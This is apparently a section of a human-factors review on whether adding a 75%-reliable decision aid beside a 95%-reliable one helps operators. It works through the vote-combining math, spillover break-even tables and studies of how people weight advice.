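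Like the nuclear guidance, Biswas and colleagues recommend showing reliability separately for each kind of task. They also suggest showing how much evidence supports each figure, since eight correct answers out of ten give a less certain estimate than 800 out of 1,000. Separate names and voices seem less useful, because they had no detectable effect on what people did in the smart-home research.

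The sizes of these effects do not carry over to operators' work. Participants in the three-task experiment learned the correct answer after every trial, but an operator may wait weeks to find out whether a diagnosis was right, or never know. Operators who use a system for months also see far more than ten answers per function. If the half-rate finding held over that time, they would stay permanently halfway between their first impression and the truth, so it can't describe long experience. The smart-home results also can't show how people behave under a heavy workload, when they can't just do the job by hand.

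Researchers could test the effect of the interface on trained operators in a simulator. Some would use four functions through one assistant, and others would use the same functions as separate tools. Within each group, half the operators would have one unreliable function and half would have none. If the unreliable function increased operators' checking of the other three more with the single assistant than with the separate tools, the shared interface would be increasing spillover.

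## A worked design decision on adding a weaker aid

Suppose a designer has an aid that is right 95% of the time and is considering adding another that is right 75% of the time. The operator is right 82% of the time unaided, as Ross measured for people watching a single video feed. The case for the new aid depends on whether it would advise on the same judgement as the old one or help with a task that has no aid yet.

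### Two aids on one yes-or-no question

In the first case, both aids answer the same question, such as whether an image contains a vehicle. We assume that the true answer is yes half the time, that each aid is as reliable when the true answer is yes as when it is no, and that the aids and the operator make their errors independently.

The 95% aid is right and the weaker aid wrong in 23.75% of cases, and the reverse happens in 3.75%. When the aids disagree, the better one is therefore right 86% of the time (odds of 19 to 3). When they agree, they are right 98% of the time.

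The operator's own judgement counts as a third vote. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) sets out the best rule for combining independent yes-or-no votes, which Nitzan and Paroush proved optimal in 1982. Each vote gets a weight equal to its log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the source's reliability, and the side with the larger total wins. The 95% aid has a weight of 2.94, the operator 1.52 and the 75% aid 1.10. Even if the operator and the weaker aid both disagree with the better aid, their combined weight is only about 2.6, which is too small to overrule it. The operator therefore does best by following the 95% aid every time, so the 75% aid can change the operator's confidence but not the accuracy of the answers.

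The table applies the rule to other pairs of aids, always with the 82% operator. "Majority" means accepting the answer that at least two of the three sources give, so the operator decides when the aids disagree.

| Aids | Best rule | Accuracy with both aids | Best accuracy with only the first aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 75% | Follow the 95% aid | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 95% and 95% | Majority | 98.0% | 95.0% |
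| 80% and 75% | Majority | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| 85% and 85% | Majority | 93.2% | 85.0% |

The 75% reliable aid adds nothing beside a 95% aid, but it adds almost seven percentage points of accuracy beside an 80% one. This is a reason, apart from trust, to choose aids of similar reliability. A new aid can improve a yes-or-no answer only if its agreement with the operator is strong enough evidence to override the best source. Beside the 95% aid, a new aid would have to be at least 81% reliable to do this.

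But equal reliability is not a goal in itself. The 95% and 75% pair has the same average reliability as two 85% aids, and it gives more accurate answers if the operator follows the 95% aid. A designer who already has a 95% aid should look for another good one, and would gain nothing by replacing the first with a worse aid just to match the second.

The mixed pair carries a risk that the uniform pairs don't. An operator who takes a majority vote of all three sources will be right 93.8% of the time, which is worse than following the 95% aid alone. One who settles disagreements by tossing a coin will be right only 85% of the time. Accuracy falls by two percentage points for each 10% of disagreements that the operator randomly settles in favor of the weaker aid.

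### When the weaker aid is still useful

Confidence is useful if the operator can check an answer by a slower, more accurate method than glancing at the image. The aids disagree on 27.5% of cases, and these contain three-quarters of the better aid's errors, so the operator can use the weaker aid to choose which answers to check. If the operator sends those cases to a colleague who is right 98% of the time, overall accuracy rises to 98.2%.

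The assumption of equal prior odds also matters. Suppose that only one image in five contains a vehicle, the better aid reports one and the operator sees none. The low prior odds and the operator's judgment almost cancel the better aid's report, leaving odds of 1.04 to 1 that a vehicle is there. The 75% aid's report can therefore decide the answer, and using it this way raises accuracy from 95.0% to 96.6%. A difference in the harm caused by each type of error has a similar effect. If a false alarm is much more harmful than a miss, the operator may want agreement from a second source, even a mediocre one, before acting.

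Graded outputs change the answer as well. A bare "yes" hides whether the aid found strong evidence or only just crossed its threshold. Sorkin (2002), in *Assessing and Improving Team Decision Making*, gives the rule for combining sources that report how strong their evidence is. It uses the detection measure *d′*. With two independent sources,

combined *d′* = √(*d*₁² + *d*₂²)

If random noise in the evidence follows a normal distribution, an unbiased aid that is 95% accurate has a *d′* of 3.29, and one that is 75% accurate has a *d′* of 1.35. Together they have a *d′* of 3.56, which corresponds to 96.2% accuracy. The pair makes about 12 fewer errors per 1,000 cases than the better aid alone, a reduction of about a quarter.

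The gain comes from the cases, about 7% of the total, in which the better aid's own evidence makes it less than 75% likely to be right. In these cases, strong evidence from the weaker aid should outweigh the better aid's. If the aids give only yes-or-no outputs, the operator can't tell these cases from the rest.

### Errors that the aids share

Two aids that use the same camera tend to fail on the same images. If half of each 95% aid's errors coincide with the other's, the pair disagrees on 5% of cases instead of 9.5%, and accuracy with the operator breaking ties falls from 98.0% to 96.6%. If all their errors coincide, adding the second aid doesn't improve accuracy.

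For graded outputs, Sorkin's equation includes the correlation *ρ* between the sources' noise. With two sources it becomes

combined *d′* = √((*d*₁² + *d*₂² − 2*ρd*₁*d*₂) / (1 − *ρ*²))

A correlation of 0.2 between the two aids reduces the benefit of adding the 75% aid from 1.2 percentage points to 0.4, and a correlation of 0.41 eliminates it. A second 95% aid would still raise accuracy to 97.5% at a correlation of 0.41, so a weak aid has to be much more independent than a strong one to be worth adding.

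Operators share errors with aids too, because some cases are hard for everyone. *Beyond AI advice* measures this on ten datasets, including skin-cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection. The researchers took cases where one person and an AI disagreed, and checked what a second person had decided independently. The second person sided with the AI on 71% of the cases where it was right, and against it on only 47% of those where it was wrong. Overall, the second person was right on about 62% of the disputed cases. If the operator breaks ties between two 95% accurate aids at that rate instead of 82%, the pair's accuracy is 96.1%, a gain of 1.1 points over one aid instead of three.

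### How people weight unequal sources

These calculations assume that the operator combines the sources correctly. In some experiments, people come close. Sorkin's participants judged whether a noisy graphical display contained a signal, and also saw estimates from 3 to 17 simulated teammates. The weights they gave each estimate, including their own, were close to ideal. Human teams in the same project also gave appropriate weights when they knew each member's expertise and bias.

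In Luan, Sorkin and colleagues (2004), *Weighting Information from Outside Sources*, participants used two sources that each combined four estimates. They favoured the source whose individual estimates were more accurate and more consistent with each other, even when both sources were equally accurate overall. When one source was more accurate overall, they gave it too much weight. For a designer with a 95% and a 75% aid, giving the better aid too much weight is the safer mistake, because the best policy for yes-or-no answers is to follow the better aid every time.

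Other research finds the opposite mistake. The review *Making better decisions in groups* describes an "equality bias", small groups' tendency to weight everyone's opinion equally despite differences in ability. Another review, *The role of metacognition in human social interactions*, describes experiments in which two people made a visual judgement together. When the researchers added noise to one partner's display, the pair did worse than the better partner alone. This loss disappeared when the partners reported their confidence through a non-verbal system that the experimenters supplied. Social pressures may explain some of the difference from Sorkin's results, and an aid on a screen exerts less social pressure than a colleague. The non-verbal system may also have made the partners' evidence easier to compare.

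People can underuse differences in reliability without any social pressure, though. In *How does explicit reliability guide choices?* (Ota, Ciston and colleagues, 2026), people saw six coloured squares, each labelled with the chance that it matched the correct colour. In the first experiment, squares labelled 65% had about twice as much influence on people's choices as squares labelled 55%, but the log-odds rule calls for three times as much. Squares labelled 50% carried no information, yet people treated them as about 62% reliable. This suggests that labelling the weaker aid "75% reliable" will not stop it from having too much influence. People also gave more weight to the squares they saw last, so the order in which two aids report could matter.

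*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* supports the same conclusion. Participants sorted shapes with the help of automated cues, and the cues' reliability affected performance less when the researchers mixed reliable and unreliable cues than when they presented them in separate blocks.

*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports the closest test of adding an adviser to an existing AI. People decided whether film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right on 15 of the 20 reviews. Those who also saw a second opinion on every review followed the AI's wrong answers less often, but also rejected more of its right ones. Their accuracy did not change significantly in the first experiment (428 participants). In the second (516 participants), it fell significantly in two of the four groups with a second opinion. Attributing the second opinion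 to a person rather than another AI made no detectable difference.

One group in the first experiment saw second opinions that matched the AI's answer only 30% of the time. Because the AI was 75% reliable, these opinions could be right on at most 55% of reviews, which is at best slightly better than guessing. They still reduced reliance on the AI more than opinions that usually agreed with it did. Disagreement lowered reliance whether the AI was right or wrong, and the same mistake would make a 75% reliable aid harmful beside a 95% reliable one.

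Operators may also underuse both advisers. This happened in *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, where Merritt, Sinha and colleagues gave people doing an X-ray screening task simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person.

Even a single 95% aid is hard to use well. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, people compared pairs of faces with help from a system that was 95% accurate. Their unaided accuracy averaged about 82%, close to that of the operator in this example. On average, they did no better with the system than it did alone, although nearly half of them equalled or beat it. Eight people corrected both of the system's errors but lost the benefit by overturning two of its correct decisions. Adding a 75% aid would give such people more reasons to overturn correct decisions.

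A designer could avoid some of these problems by asking a second person instead of buying a second aid. *Beyond AI advice* tested this arrangement using existing data. One person and an AI judge each case separately, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. Across the ten datasets, this was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. When correct advice contradicted their own view, people accepted it only 34% of the time. The arrangement requires more staff time, because between 22% and 49% of cases needed the second person. If the aid is 95% accurate, both operators are 82% accurate, and all errors are independent, the expected accuracy is 95.3%, only slightly better than always following the aid.

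### A new aid on a separate task

Now suppose that the 75% aid would serve a task that has no aid. The designer then has to weigh any improvement on that task against the harm from spillover to the task that already has one.

Let *N*₁ be the number of decisions on the old task and *C*₁ the cost of an error there, and let *N*₂ and *C*₂ be the same quantities for the new task. If spillover lowers accuracy on the old task by *L* percentage points, the new aid is worth adding when it raises accuracy on its own task by more than

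*L* × (*N*₁*C*₁) / (*N*₂*C*₂)

In Ross's mixed pairs, agreement with the better aid dropped by about two points, which is a cautious starting figure for *L*. On a yes-or-no task, an operator who rejects two more recommendations in every 100 loses at most two correct answers, and fewer if some of those recommendations were wrong. The loss can exceed two points only if the operator also starts to accept more of the aid's errors.

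The gauge experiments suggest that spillover can be larger. An operator who made no distinction between the two aids would treat both as 85% reliable and might follow the better one ten percentage points less often. The table gives the break-even gain for both sizes of spillover.

| Importance of the old task relative to the new one (*N*₁*C*₁ / *N*₂*C*₂) | Gain needed if spillover costs 2 points | Gain needed if spillover costs 10 points |
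|---|---|---|
| Half | 1 point | 5 points |
| Equal | 2 points | 10 points |
| Twice | 4 points | 20 points |
| Ten times | 20 points | Impossible |

In the last row, a ten-point loss would require a gain of 100 points. If the operator has several good aids, the designer should add up the expected losses across all of them.

How much a 75% aid can contribute depends on how well the operator does the new task alone. The next table shows the gain from following the aid every time, and the most an operator could gain by combining the aid's graded evidence with their own.

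| Operator's accuracy alone | Always following the 75% aid | Ideal combination |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | +15 points | +16 points |
| 70% | +5 points | +10 points |
| 82% | −7 points | +5 points |

Real operators will usually gain less than the ideal. Ross's participants gained no accuracy from the 75% aid, and if the gain is zero, any spillover makes the new aid a net loss. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* reports that a diagnostic aid improved novices' detection accuracy but made no significant difference to certified screeners, although the contrast between the groups fell just short of significance. Without bias, the average *d′* scores would correspond to about 75% accuracy for the novices and 88% for the screeners.

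Suppose an operator makes 400 decisions a shift with the 95% aid and 100 on the new task, where errors are twice as serious. The old task then carries twice the weight of the new one, so accuracy on the new task must rise by four points to offset the small spillover and by 20 to offset the large one. If the operator is 70% accurate alone on the new task and would follow the new aid every time, the five-point gain justifies adding the aid if the spillover is small. If the spillover is large, even ideal use of the aid would not be enough. The designer therefore needs to know the size of the spillover, but no experiment has compared a good aid alone with the same aid beside a poor one on another task.

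This calculation covers only accuracy. If the 75% aid saves time without improving the answers, the operator could use that time on the old task, and the designer should count any resulting improvement there as part of the gain.

### An order for the designer's choices

Improving the weak aid should come first, because it helps in both arrangements. When both aids make the same judgement and give yes-or-no outputs, raising the weak aid from 75% to 80% would not help, because it needs to reach 81% to affect the answer. At 85%, majority voting would bring total accuracy to 95.9%. Raising the old aid from 95% to 96% would do about as much if the operator followed it, so the designer should compare the costs of the two projects. Giving the weak aid a different sensor may also be worthwhile, even if its reliability stays the same, because it would then share fewer errors with the old aid.

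If improving the weaker aid is too expensive, the next option is to withhold it. This loses no accuracy when both aids inform the same yes-or-no judgement, the prior odds are roughly equal, and there is no way to check disagreements. If the weaker aid would support a separate task, withholding it is the right choice when the likely gain is below the break-even figure.

The designer can also keep the weaker aid without always showing its output to the operator. Software could combine graded evidence from both aids and display one answer, which would achieve the 96.2% without requiring the operator to weight the evidence. Alternatively, the system could show the weaker aid's answer only on request. In a third experiment by Lu and colleagues, people who asked for second opinions that usually agreed with the AI followed fewer of the AI's wrong answers without rejecting more of its right ones.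 But these people had chosen to ask, so they may have differed from the comparison group.

If the operator has to see the aid's output, the next choice is to show its confidence. The display should do this for each case, since the operator can't tell from an overall figure of 75% which answers are strong. Hiding weak outputs is probably better than labeling them, given how people treated the worthless squares in the study by Ota and colleagues. Under the normal-distribution model, the 75% aid's evidence is at least as strong as that behind a typical answer from the 95% aid in only about 7% of cases. An aid limited to those cases would rarely interrupt the operator, and would be right about 97% of the time when it did. The designer must first check that the aid's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

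The remaining choice is to accept the aid and log reliance on each aid separately. Logging has to begin before the new aid arrives, or there will be no baseline for the old one. Detecting a fall in agreement from 85% to 83% takes about 5,300 decisions before the change and another 5,300 after it. In the example, each period would last 13 or 14 shifts. Detecting a ten-point fall would take only about 250 decisions in each period. Both figures are minimums, because decisions by the same operator are not fully independent.

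The designer can use the break-even formula in reverse to set a limit in advance on the accuracy loss allowed on the old task. If the new aid raises accuracy by five points on its own task, and the old task is twice as important, the gain offsets a loss of up to 2.5 points on the old task. If the logged loss is larger, the designer should withdraw the new aid.
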